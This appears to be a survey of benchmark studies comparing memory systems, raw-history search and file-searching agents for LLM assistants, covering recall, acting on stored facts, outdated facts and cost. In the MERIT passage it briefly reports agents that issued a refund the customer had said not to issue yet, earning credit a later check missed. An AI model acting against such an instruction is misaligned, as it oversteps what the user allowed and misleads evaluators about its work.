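Retests can make a system look worse than it is by running it with unsuitable default settings. He and colleagues changed several defaults and checked what difference this made on LongMemEval. Their changes mostly helped:

- A-MEM scored 84% when it fetched 15 notes and 73% with its default of five.
- HippoRAG 2 rose from 68.2% to 78.2% when it fetched ten entries instead of five.
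- LightMem rose from 70.6% to 78.8% when it read the assistant's messages as well as the user's.
- MemOS rose from 45.6% to 76.6% with its reranker switched on.

A few changes did some harm. SimpleMem, for example, scored 34.7% on PersonaMem-v2 with Qwen3.5-4B, and would have scored 37.5% with its default settings.

So He and colleagues don't seem to have rigged the test against memory systems. But changing a single setting moved scores by 8 to 31 points, more than the gap between most memory systems and search. The systems' developers might have found even better settings. That possibility is a more serious worry for Wang's retest, which ran Mem0 with its default configuration, and for Huang and colleagues' retest, which took each method's settings from its original implementation.

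The search baseline was less sensitive. He and colleagues tried five embedding models and four rerankers in one-round search, and with Qwen3.6-27B the LongMemEval score stayed between 74.6% and 78.2%. The score was much steadier than in Wang's experiment, probably because keyword search and reranking can make up for a weak embedding model. This is also a practical advantage, since a developer is less likely to choose a setup that performs badly.

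The comparison may also be unfair because two-round search got a second attempt while the memory systems kept their own search procedures. A-MEM might also improve if the model could check its results and search again. The fairest way to compare the stores is therefore against one-round search, where A-MEM and a few others do slightly better on some tests. But the two-round result matters more to a developer deciding where to use model calls, because on LongMemEval one extra call per question helped more than any of the stores did.

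### Whether recall questions favour raw text

Most of these benchmarks use questions about something in the history, often worded like the original. To see how easy such questions are, He and colleagues ran a crude keyword search on 15 memory benchmarks. It takes the two rarest words in the question and looks for passages that contain both, then for passages that contain either. With Qwen3.6-27B, this was enough to answer more than half the questions on six of the benchmarks, including 58.8% on LoCoMo, where the full one-round search got 75.3%. Search already answers most questions on such tests, so a memory system has more room to do worse than to do better.

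Other benchmarks leave more room to improve on one-round search, which scored only 28.6% on MINT-Eval and 46.8% on PersonaMem-v2. On PersonaMem-v2, the same model scored 72.9% when it received exactly the right evidence. Memory systems have improved on one-round search only a little so far. Their best scores with that model were 33.3% on MINT-Eval and 50.2% on PersonaMem-v2.

Bao and colleagues found a more extreme case in MEME, a benchmark about facts that change. Some of its questions are about how a change to one fact alters others that depend on it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 82.3% of these correctly when given the relevant evidence, but only 3.7% with raw search. The best memory system scored 9.2%. Neither approach reliably finds the chain of facts the model needs.

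An assistant should also use what it remembers when nobody asks about it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user who once mentions that every public endpoint of a web service needs a rate limit, and later asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The request doesn't mention rate limits, so a search based on its wording may not find the rule. BRIDGE roughly matched the published scores of more complex systems on LongMemEval, which tests recall, but results differed more when systems had to apply what they remembered without being asked. LangMem, which extracts separate facts, did best at following stated rules, while BRIDGE did best at following patterns that the user had only demonstrated.

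Current memory systems still often fail to apply a stored fact to an indirectly related request. In *Keep It InMind* (2026), six memory systems succeeded at most 14.4% of the time, compared with 16.0% for a single search of the raw history. Some of these systems were nearly perfect when asked for a stored fact directly.

He and colleagues extended their comparison to agents that learn from past tasks. The baseline finds the two most similar earlier tasks and puts their full records in the prompt. The four memory systems instead distil past tasks into workflows, strategies, insights or skills. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-4B.

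| Benchmark | No memory | Search for similar past tasks | Range of the four memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 52.2 | 73.1 | 47.0 to 76.1 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 45.9 | 38.4 | 34.3 to 44.5 |
| Mind2Web (using websites) | 48.5 | 45.3 | 43.6 to 49.9 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 21.6 | 11.5 to 20.3 |
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 12.5 | 22.6 | 10.7 to 22.6 |
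| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 61.0 | 69.0 | 51.0 to 78.0 |

Memory systems did better here than on the recall questions, beating vector search in nine of 24 comparisons. Six of those nine were on the two web benchmarks, where long records of past tasks seem to distract the model. No memory system won consistently. G-Memory led by nine points on τ²-Bench but lost to vector search on BigCodeBench. On WebShop, the agent did best without any memory.

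## Agents that search the raw history themselves

Two-round search lets the model ask for more evidence once. An agent that can open files can instead keep searching the raw log, looking up a word, reading the lines around each match and then trying another word. A program saves the history unchanged and no model writes notes in advance, so storage needs no model calls. The agent does all its work when a question arrives, and is agentic only in how it reads the history.

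### Letta's file test

Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports an early test of this idea. Letta put LoCoMo conversations in files and gave an agent running GPT-4o mini three main tools: an embedding search, a text search called grep that lists lines matching a pattern, and a tool for submitting an answer. Letta considered the model too weak to work without rules, so it required the agent to start with an embedding search. The agent then chose its own queries and decided when to stop. For example, it could shorten "How does Calvin stay motivated when faced with setbacks?" to "Calvin motivation setbacks".

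The agent scored 74.0%, compared with the 68.5% that Letta cites for Mem0's graph version. It also scored about a point higher than full context had in Mem0's own test with the same model, though Letta does not say how it graded the answers. Letta argues that models use file tools better than specialised memory tools because they get a lot of training on coding tasks. That may be true, but Letta did not compare the agent with a single embedding search or report how many calls the agent made. Every question also began with vector search, so the result doesn't show that an agent can do without it.

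Letta also disputed a LoCoMo score that Mem0 had published for MemGPT. Letta's researchers, who created MemGPT, said they could find no way to load the conversations into it without substantially rewriting the code, and that Mem0 had not answered their requests for an explanation. Letta sells a platform for running such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute. Mem0 now advertises its score of 92.5 on LoCoMo beside Letta's 74.0. The comparison means little because Mem0 has not disclosed its model, which may be much stronger than the GPT-4o mini that Letta used.

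### A file-searching agent on five kinds of task

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*, tested a file-searching agent much more widely. They compared it with eight memory systems, which seem to include full context. The tests included questions about personal conversations (LoCoMo), a collection of 9,811 passages (HotpotQA), and records of an agent's actions (AMABench), as well as memory stress tests (MemoryAgentBench) and tasks in which the agent had to act. Qwen3-32B built the stores and answered the questions in most of the tests.

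The agent, DCI-Lite, comes from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and was designed to search document collections with ordinary terminal commands. It had the best average rank of all the methods. The table shows some of them. Scores are percentages, and the MemoryAgentBench column averages four subtests.

| Method | LoCoMo | HotpotQA | AMABench, household | AMABench, web | AMABench, database | MemoryAgentBench | Average rank, including acting tasks |
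|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI-Lite | 45.0 | 87.5 | 32.2 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 3.67 |
| Full context | 61.5 | 58.0 | 26.9 | 43.9 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 4.00 |
| HippoRAG | 58.0 | 83.5 | 10.9 | 28.6 | 23.0 | 39.0 | 4.17 |
| LightMem | 62.0 | 78.5 | 9.4 | 25.3 | 15.6 | 37.0 | 5.11 |
| Mem-T | 66.5 | 63.5 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 6.06 |
| PlugMem | 53.0 | 63.5 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 39.0 | 6.94 |

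DCI-Lite's lead depends on three benchmarks that require acting, where Chen and colleagues say most methods differ by no more than sampling noise. Without those three, full context would lead with an average rank of 3.50, compared with 4.17 for DCI-Lite. The main table also has no row for plain vector search, so it's unclear whether DCI-Lite beats the cheapest alternative.

On LoCoMo, DCI-Lite came last. Chen and colleagues attribute this to questions that require combining evidence. They estimate that for 60.7% of LoCoMo questions, no single retrieved turn contains the answer, compared with 17.7% on HotpotQA and about 10% on two parts of AMABench. An index can combine scattered facts in advance, but the agent has to find and combine them itself. Qwen3-32B may not have been good enough at this, since stronger models later did much better on LoCoMo with similar tools.

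The prebuilt stores did worst on AMABench, where Chen and colleagues identified two kinds of failure. In the first, the evidence never enters the store. For example, one question is which step returned from a product page and how many times the agent had scrolled before it. HippoRAG turns text into a graph of entities and their relationships, so it drops step numbers and actions. In the second, the evidence is in the store but the search doesn't return it. PlugMem keeps the raw record, but its search picks one part of the store and returns a short note, and the answering model can't retrieve more.

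Chen and colleagues separated the two failures by having Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.5, check whether each store still contained the answers to 60 AMABench questions. HippoRAG's store contained 10% of the answers, SimpleMem's 35% and PlugMem's 98%. PlugMem scored only 17% to 25% on the three parts of AMABench, so most of its errors must have come after storage.

An index can still use fewer tokens overall than searching the raw history if enough questions share it. On AMABench, LightMem's total fell below DCI-Lite's after about two questions, and HippoRAG's after about 32. The benchmark asks 12 questions per record, which is enough to make up for the tokens spent building LightMem's index but not HippoRAG's. However, LightMem scored 10 to 23 points lower than DCI-Lite. The figure for HippoRAG is doubtful, because the same paper reports that it used 12,800 tokens per AMABench question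 after building the index, compared with 8,800 for DCI-Lite. At those rates, HippoRAG's total would never fall below DCI-Lite's.

### AutoMEM

Chen and colleagues then built AutoMEM, which gives a file-searching agent an index as an additional tool. At each step, a model chooses one of four actions:

- search the raw records for a text pattern
- read a record by its identifier
- send a short collection to the answering model in full
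- query a graph built from LightMem's summaries.

After each action, another call judges whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the judge describes what is missing and the model chooses another action. A final call writes the answer. LightMem's fixed pipeline writes the memories, so the model controls only their retrieval.

AutoMEM scored 67.3% on LoCoMo, 22 points more than DCI-Lite and six more than full context. It beat Mem-T by only 0.8 points, which is less than two answers on a test of 200 questions. When Chen and colleagues counted all twelve tests separately, AutoMEM had the best average rank, 3.10, compared with 4.10 for DCI-Lite and 4.93 for full context.

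AutoMEM scored higher than full context but used more tokens, about 24,800 per LoCoMo question plus 5,500 for each question's share of building the memory, compared with 19,800 for full context. A single-pass version runs the text search, the reading and the graph query together and doesn't evaluate the results. It scored 63.5% and used 12,400 tokens per question, including the build. This version seems to be the better trade-off on LoCoMo, although its two-point lead over full context is only slightly larger than the noise that Chen and colleagues estimate for that test.

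### Three coding agents on one conversation

Peng's experiment shows how much the result depends on the model. It compared seven methods on one LoCoMo conversation, using GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Three of the methods were the coding agents Pi, Codex and Claude Code. Each agent started a new session for every question, with the conversation in a single file. The cheap baseline was a keyword search that fetched the eight best-matching turns and two turns on either side of each. Peng did not test embedding search over the raw turns.

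The table gives the share of answers judged correct and the cost per question. It leaves out the cost of building the Mem0 and Zep stores.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 74%, 0.03 cents | 82%, 0.02 cents | 90%, 1.3 cents |
| Full context | 74%, 0.28 cents | 92%, 0.19 cents | 95%, 11.7 cents |
| Mem0 | 78%, 0.13 cents | 80%, 0.11 cents | 95%, 7.4 cents |
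| Zep | 43%, 0.01 cents | 51%, 0.01 cents | 87%, 0.8 cents |
| Pi | 63%, 1.6 cents | 91%, 0.32 cents | 99%, 4.6 cents |
| Codex | 28%, 0.31 cents | 88%, 0.50 cents | 98%, 16.7 cents |
| Claude Code | 29%, 0.20 cents | 91%, 0.82 cents | 97%, 18.7 cents |

Claude Code, Codex and Pi all did worse than a single keyword search when they ran on GPT-4o-mini. Claude Code almost always answered without opening the conversation file, and Codex did the same for a quarter of the questions. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three agents scored higher than every other method, but Codex and Claude Code also cost more than putting the whole conversation in the prompt. Pi cost less than half as much as the whole-conversation prompt. It read about 10,000 tokens per question, most of them from the cache.

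Pi with Claude Opus 5.5 cost 3.3 cents more per question than keyword search and got nine more questions right per hundred, which works out to 37 cents per additional correct answer. A user who could accept 92% accuracy would do better with GPT-6 Luna and full context, which cost about one twenty-fourth as much per question as Pi with Claude Opus 5.5.

Part of Pi's lead came from the setup, which gave photo captions only to the agents. A speaker shares a photo in 116 of the 419 turns, and the other methods received only the text of those turns. Pi answered seven questions that full context missed, and the evidence for six of them was in a turn with a photo. On the 88 questions whose evidence involved no photos, Pi scored 100%, full context and Mem0 99%, and keyword search 94%. So with a strong model, agent search cost less than full context but was hardly more accurate.

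Pi's only miss was due to an error in the answer key, which credits one speaker with a painting that the other had shared. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* found errors in 6.4% of the benchmark's answer key. At that rate, the key would be wrong for about ten of Peng's 152 questions. This conversation may have fewer errors than the others, or Peng's lenient judge may have accepted some answers that didn't match the key. Either way, a difference between 95% and 99% is weak evidence that one system is better than another.

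### Who writes the store and who reads it

Building Mem0's store cost $0.56 with GPT-4o-mini, $0.45 with GPT-6 Luna and $25.88 with Claude Opus 5.5. Compared with full context, the store would pay for itself after 372, 545 and 596 questions respectively, but the test had only 152. Compared with keyword search, the store would never pay for itself with any of the models. Mem0 fetched 200 facts per question, so reading from it also cost more than keyword search. With Claude Opus 5.5, reading from Mem0 cost more than running Pi, too.

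Peng then had each model answer from the stores that the other models had written:

| Memory system and answering model | Store written by GPT-4o-mini | Store written by GPT-6 Luna | Store written by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, answers by GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 74% | 89% |
| Mem0, answers by GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 80% | 91% |
| Mem0, answers by Claude Opus 5.5 | 84% | 81% | 95% |
| Zep, answers by GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 52% | 66% |
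| Zep, answers by GPT-6 Luna | 43% | 51% | 71% |
| Zep, answers by Claude Opus 5.5 | 45% | 55% | 87% |

The model that wrote the memories (the writer) affected scores more than the model that answered from them (the reader). With GPT-4o-mini initially in both roles, switching the reader to Claude Opus 5.5 raised Mem0's score by 6 points and Zep's by 2. Switching the writer to Claude Opus 5.5 raised them by 11 and 23 points. A developer who upgrades only the answering model will therefore get little benefit if an old model wrote the store, a problem that agents searching the raw history don't have.

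A generally stronger model doesn't always write better memories, though. GPT-6 Luna did much better than GPT-4o-mini when given the full context, but the Mem0 store it wrote gave slightly worse results with all three readers. The differences are only three or four points on one conversation, so they could be due to chance.

### The loop, the model or the record

A file-searching agent may do well because it searches repeatedly, because its model is strong or because the history is unaltered. Peng's results suggest that the model matters a great deal, since Codex went from 28% to 98% with the same tools and file. The effects of the other two are less clear, because the study includes no version of Pi limited to one search.

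In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test with their own system, ReFind. ReFind keeps the raw conversation and gives the model a keyword search, which it can use for up to four rounds. Each search returns the best-matching turns with their neighbours. The search favours sessions with several matches, skips sessions the model has already seen and can restrict results to a range of dates. The model saves useful passages as it goes, and a separate call writes the answer. GPT-5-mini ran all the versions below.

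| Version | LongMemEval-S, 50 questions | LongMemEval-M, 15 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReFind | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| One search only | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Several searches with a plain keyword tool | 78.7% | 82.2% |
| Full ReFind with embeddings instead of keywords | 91.3% | 82.2% |

Repeated searching helped, especially on the longer histories, but on the shorter ones a single search with the better tool beat several with the plain one. Keyword search did slightly better than embedding search, though each question on the longer set is worth 6.7 points, so the two may be equally good. Repeated searching took about five model calls per question, compared with two for a single search.

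ReFind also worked with a weak model, GPT-4o mini. It averaged 58.2% on six tests, compared with 48.8% for a single keyword search and 53.2% for HippoRAG 2, though Li and colleagues took those comparison scores from another paper. Letta's agent also used GPT-4o mini and had to search before it could answer. So a weak model may be able to run a search loop if a program limits its choices, even if it fails with the open-ended tools of a coding agent.

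The program around the model may matter even when the model is strong, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same text search in two agent programs and tested it on 116 LongMemEval questions. It scored 93.1% in their own program, Chronos, and 76.7% in Claude Code. In what looks like the same condition in their second experiment, it scored 89.7% in Chronos and 94.0% in Claude Code. The files it searched also contained dated events extracted in advance, so the history wasn't entirely raw.

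With GPT-5.4, Codex's score fell from 93.1% to 55.2% when the search tool wrote its results to a file that the agent then had to open. The search was the same, so Sen and colleagues suggest that the agent handled the extra step unreliably.

The value of an intact record seems to depend on the question. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) tested an agent with a small context window of about 33,000 tokens. Their system, GrepMem, summarises the conversation when the window is nearly full, but a program also saves every message in a log that the model can search by text pattern. They compared GrepMem with summaries alone and with a MemGPT-style memory, so the study is one of the few tests of agentic memory in the strict sense. All three systems used a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained with reinforcement learning.

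| Task | Summaries alone | MemGPT-style memory | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling exact values | 13.9% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Finding and counting log entries | 6.6% | 50.0% | 95.3% |
| Questions about an agent's past actions | 45.2% | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| Research on three questions at once | 38.1% | 39.9% | 46.9% |

Summaries lost nearly all the exact values, while both systems that kept the messages could recover those values. GrepMem's large lead on log entries probably comes from its search tool, which can count matches without printing them. On the first two tasks together, GrepMem used 29% as many tokens as the MemGPT-style memory. On questions about past actions, it used 2.3 times as many tokens as summaries alone and scored less than a point higher. Many of those questions concern causes and changes, which a summary can preserve.

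GrepMem's nine-point lead on the research task is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from the baseline getting worse during reinforcement learning. Before that training, summaries alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%. Training lowered the score for summaries alone and raised GrepMem's.

With text search, the model has to guess words that appear in the history. For the restaurant question, searching for "home" might miss Berlin, but "moved" or "live in" would probably find it. GrepMem lists matches in chronological order, so it could show Paris before Berlin, and the model could see which city is current. No earlier model call would have needed to update or delete anything.

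### When the history is too large to search cheaply

Agent search can use many tokens even on a short history. *LMEB* (2026) tested a grep agent running DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LoCoMo, where it had to find the relevant messages but not answer the question. The agent ranked messages better than an embedding search with a reranker, by five points on questions that need one fact and eight on questions that need several. But it used an average of 80,300 tokens on the first kind and 208,600 on the second, about three and eight times the length of a whole LoCoMo conversation, even at the higher estimate of 26,000 tokens. Much of this is presumably repeated input, which a cache would make cheaper.

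Longer histories don't necessarily make this worse. GrepMem remained accurate on the first two tasks in its table when the input grew from 33,000 to 968,000 tokens. A computer can scan a few megabytes of text almost instantly, and a search for an exact identifier returns few lines no matter how long the log is. Searching becomes difficult when a term matches thousands of lines and the model has to sort through them.

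Li, Zhang and colleagues found a limit of this kind in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*. With 100,000 web documents, an agent using terminal commands reached 80.0% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for the same model using an embedding search tool, and cost 29% less. Both versions could search repeatedly, so the advantage came from the tools rather than from repeated searching. But on a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent ran out of tool calls on 20 of the 100 questions.

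These are collections of web pages, and one person's chats with an assistant would take a long time to reach that size. A company that stored all its agents' records in one place could reach it much sooner. The developer could divide the records by customer or project, so that each search covers only a small part.

The agent can also start with an ordinary index. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) proposes a keyword search that selects a limited set of documents, which the agent then explores with its file tools. *Dr-DCI* (2026) tested a similar design, in which the agent retrieves documents into a workspace that it can expand as it goes. When the collection grew from 100,000 to 10 million documents, the workspace stayed at roughly 1,000 to 1,400 documents and the total cost at about $4 to $5, but correct answers fell from 80 to 70 out of 100. Building the index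 requires no language model, so the developer still avoids the cost of building a written memory, but the agent can only find evidence in documents that the index search returns.

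## Experiments on agents that must act on what they remember

An assistant can store a fact and still fail to use it when it is relevant. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to polish an email that mentions a peanut allergy. The assistant records the allergy, but when the user later asks for a Thai dish, it suggests pad thai with crushed peanuts.

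Unlike most questions about the past, a request for action often doesn't mention the fact the agent needs. The agent then has to notice that a stored fact is relevant, find it, tell it apart from outdated versions and use it in a reply or a tool call. LoCoMo tests little of this. *MemoryArena* (2026) reports that agents with near-maximum scores on benchmarks like LoCoMo did poorly on linked tasks such as web navigation and planning.

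Feng and colleagues tested recall and action separately, using 1,000 preferences of 50 simulated users. For each preference, they asked one direct question and made one request that the preference should have influenced. The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with full context, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of recalled preferences acted on was 16.3% with full context, 31.8% with vector search using OpenAI's larger embedding model, and 54.6% with Mem0. Mem0's result is one of the better ones for a memory store written by a language model, though Mem0 is a fixed pipeline and GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by current standards.

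Letta, which gives the model control over its memory, did no better than vector search at recall. When asked directly, it recalled 89.5% of the preferences that users had stated outright and 14.3% of those they had mentioned in passing, compared with 97.6% and 20.0% for vector search. The model, GPT-4o-mini, may have been too weak to decide well what to save and when to search.

Searching repeatedly doesn't always help. Suppose a user who keeps a cat asks about lilies, which are toxic to cats. *Keep It InMind* points out that even the query "what about this user could make lilies dangerous?" finds nothing, because no stored fact resembles it. Asking whether the user keeps a cat would work, but the model would first have to connect lilies with cats. Even when a system retrieves the right fact, the model may leave it out of the tool call. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that these omissions account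 for a growing share of failures as memory systems improve, although missed retrievals were still the largest category.

### MERIT's linked sessions

Tests that require agents to act on what they remember don't always show which memory system is better. Most differences between systems on Chen and colleagues' interactive tasks were within the noise, and He and colleagues compared systems that learn from past tasks and found that none was consistently best. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, got clearer results with MERIT, a benchmark whose main tasks are impossible without memory.

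MERIT groups sessions into sequences of four to six. In one session, for example, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer tells the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session, the customer may change the amount. The customer then asks for the refund without repeating the amount, and the agent succeeds only if it updates the shop's database correctly.

A program checks that the amount doesn't appear in the final session's inputs or the initial database, and that the agent can't work it out with its tools. In early runs, some agents issued the refund in the first session and got credit for it in the last, so MERIT now counts a success only if the database reaches the correct state during the final session. In the pilot, agents without memory scored zero on all the tasks that required memory, but 83% to 100% on tasks that didn't.

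Mishra and Mishra compared six conditions:

- no memory
- full context, with the transcripts of all earlier sessions
- vector search
- a summary that a model rewrites after each session
- a fact store, in which a model extracts facts and new values overwrite old ones
- a hybrid of the fact store and vector search.

The last three are fixed pipelines, because the program writes after each session and reads at fixed points. The experiment tests whether a model should write memories, but not whether it should decide when to write them. The study covered 23,440 scored sessions and cost $42.57, including every token used by the memory systems.

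The table shows success rates in the pilot, where GPT-4.1 mini ran the agent and wrote the memories. Each score seems to be based on only 20 tasks, so a ten-point difference is two tasks.

| What the task needs | Memory | Customer support | IT operations | Personal assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | Vector search | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| One fact | Fact store | 100% | 55% | 80% |
| Several facts | Vector search | 30% | 95% | 100% |
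| Several facts | Fact store | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| The latest value of a changed fact | Vector search | 70% | 35% | 45% |
| The latest value of a changed fact | Fact store | 95% | 75% | 100% |

On tasks with changed facts, the fact store averaged 90% and vector search 50%. Vector search averaged 15 points higher than the fact store on tasks that needed one fact and 10 points higher on tasks that needed several. The fact store did worst in IT operations, where the model failed to extract some of the facts. Hand-written extraction patterns, which need no model calls, had scored 100% on the IT tasks that needed several facts, compared with 40% for extraction by the model. But Mishra and Mishra had to tune those patterns for each domain.

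Vector search usually found the changed facts. It put the latest value in the prompt in 55 sessions, but the agent acted on it in only 30, a failure rate of 45%. The true failure rate is probably a little lower, because a human check of 100 sessions found seven in which the automatic measure had missed a use of the memory. Agents often saw the old and new values together, without dates to show which was current. Full context kept the sessions in order and succeeded on 95% to 100% of these tasks. The hybrid succeeded on 50% to 80%, because its vector search brought back old values that the fact store had overwritten.

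Mishra and Mishra then repeated the test with three models and, for GPT-4.1 mini, three random seeds. On changed facts, vector search scored from 30% to 95% across models and domains, the fact store from 70% to 100%, and the running summary from 80% to 100%. In customer support, vector search with GPT-4.1 mini scored 45%, 90% and 75% on the three seeds, so a single run could have been badly misleading. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 5, vector search scored 75%, and the fact store and the summary scored 100%.

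Some actions failed even though the agent remembered the relevant details. With full context, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75% on changed refunds. It quoted the remembered amounts but sometimes asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the customer's claims. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct behaviour for a real support agent.

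### The cost of memory in MERIT

On the easiest customer-support tasks, the fact store was both cheaper and more accurate than vector search.

| Memory | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| None | $0.00046 |
| Fact store | $0.00066 |
| Vector search | $0.00073 |
| Running summary | $0.00095 |
| Hybrid | $0.00111 |
| Full context | $0.00126 |

The fact store probably cost less because extracted facts are shorter than passages from old sessions. That saving can exceed the cost of writing to memory when an agent reads its memory about as often as it writes to it, as in MERIT. However, the difference is only about $70 per million sessions. In IT operations, where extraction worked badly, vector search increased success the most per extra dollar.

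### Why outdated facts cause trouble

Vector search can easily return an outdated fact instead of the current one, because both match the question. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often this happens with 468 real facts that had changed over time, such as a cyclist's team. Vector search ranked an outdated version first for 53% of them.

Sorting the two closest results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but left the outdated one in the prompt. Murshed compared two methods that always ranked the same statement first and differed only in whether outdated versions appeared below it. When the prompt showed no dates, the outdated versions lowered accuracy by 29.5 points for one answering model and 65.6 for another. The models were answering questions rather than taking actions, but the result is consistent with the failures in MERIT.

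Removing old versions requires recognising that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed tested a common method, which overwrites the most similar entry if its embedding is close enough. The method returned the current fact first 85.9% of the time when every statement used the person's full name. The rate fell to 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Sorting by date was more robust, at 73.7%, and needs no language model.

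Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested how much harm outdated memories can do. In their main test, an agent has to choose a tool for each task, and the tool that works changes without warning. TEPA labels each memory with what it is about and counts how often later results support or contradict it. With *s* supporting and *f* contradicting results, it estimates the memory's reliability as

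(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

TEPA stops using a memory if its score falls below 0.3 after at least five results. A memory with three supporting results would need nine contradicting ones to fall that low, so a second rule uses only recent results and can remove a memory from use after three of them. TEPA keeps the removed memories in an archive.

| Test, after the reversal | No memory | Keep every memory active | TEPA |
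|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choosing a tool, with real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| Following user preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

In all three tests, keeping every memory active was worse than having no memory. Simple overwriting also scored only 21.0% in the first test, because it saved a new memory only after a success and the old memory kept leading the agent to the wrong tool. For preferences, Zhou and colleagues used a version of TEPA that also tests new memories before using them. This version did no better than having no memory over the whole preference test.

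These three tests use deterministic programs instead of a language model. They show that an outdated memory can do harm, but a language model might notice the failures and try something else. In a fourth test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about changed facts. TEPA and simple overwriting both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% when every fact stayed active. TEPA depends on accurate labels. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of them in the first test, success after the reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%.

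### Memory across repeated attempts

Memory can also save an agent from rediscovering the same information. In *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (Li and Tao, 2026), agents attempted each task five times. After each attempt, a model extracted facts for the next one, such as the name of the database table that held the answer. Later attempts could then skip listing the tables.

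| Benchmark | Memory | Solved at least once in five attempts | Agent calls | Memory calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL (database questions) | None | 49.0% | 1,310 | 0 | $2.20 |
| WikiSQL | Extracted facts | 47.1% | 985 | 255 | $2.66 |
| KGQA (questions about a graph of facts) | None | 31.9% | 6,698 | 0 | $60 |
| KGQA | Extracted facts | 31.9% | 4,947 | 750 | $64 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | None | 23.6% | 6,675 | 0 | $85 |
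| Terminal-Bench | Extracted facts | 25.8% | 6,461 | 440 | $105 |

None of the accuracy differences is statistically significant. With memory, attempts were 20% shorter on WikiSQL and 26% shorter on KGQA. On WikiSQL, the system made 70 fewer calls, even counting the memory calls, but cost 21% more. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost nearly four times as much per token, extracted the facts. If the same extraction had been charged at Haiku's price, the total would have been about $1.94, less than the cost without memory. It is unclear whether Haiku would have extracted equally useful facts.

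Li and Tao also had a model write advice after each attempt. On WikiSQL, the agent took the shortcut of not listing the tables in 77% of later attempts when it had only the extracted facts, but in 20% when it also had the advice, because the advice often told it to list the tables first. Adding another kind of memory can therefore make the existing memories less useful.

Li and Tao did not include vector search, and the program decided when to extract facts. Their result supports using a model to write memories when an agent will work with the same database or graph again, but they did not test agentic memory in the strict sense.

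### Letting the agent clear its own prompt

*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) gives the model more freedom. The model can replace any tool result in its prompt with a short note, and the program archives the original so that the model can recover it. The program sends occasional reminders, but the model chooses which results to remove and what to write in each note.

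In the main test, an agent repaired a failing checkout in an online shop and then worked on an unrelated program. Franke compared one run that used this form of forgetting with one that did not.

| | Keep everything | Agent-controlled forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Model requests | 121 | 185 |
| Total input tokens | 45.8 million | 23.0 million |
| Final prompt | 912,492 tokens | 231,951 tokens |
| Time | 1,730 seconds | 2,025 seconds |
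| Estimated cost | About $4.38 | $1.28 to $1.44 |

Both agents passed the two checks on the first task, and neither fully completed the second. Forgetting made the work take 17% longer but cut its cost by about 70%, even after counting cache discounts.

Chance may account for much of that saving. The agent that kept everything received a single browser result of 2.5 million characters and included it in more than 40 further requests. At four characters per token, this would have added over 25 million input tokens, more than the whole difference between the runs. The other agent seems never to have received a result that large, since all 26 results it archived totaled 2.2 million characters. The test shows how many tokens one useless result can add, but a fair comparison would give both agents the same results.

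In another test, where agents built an application, forgetting cost slightly more ($3.51 to $3.58) than keeping everything ($3.46). In an earlier design task, forgetting used 63% fewer tokens, but the answer scored 4 out of 12 instead of 6. The agent never recovered anything from the archive in the main test, so that test doesn't show whether recovery works.

A much larger study gives more reason for caution. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents 9,400 times while a program deleted random parts of their prompts. When the program waited two turns before deleting, 37 of 42 comparisons showed no significant loss in tasks solved. But agents often fetched the missing material again, usually 1.5 to five times as often as they reread material still in the prompt.

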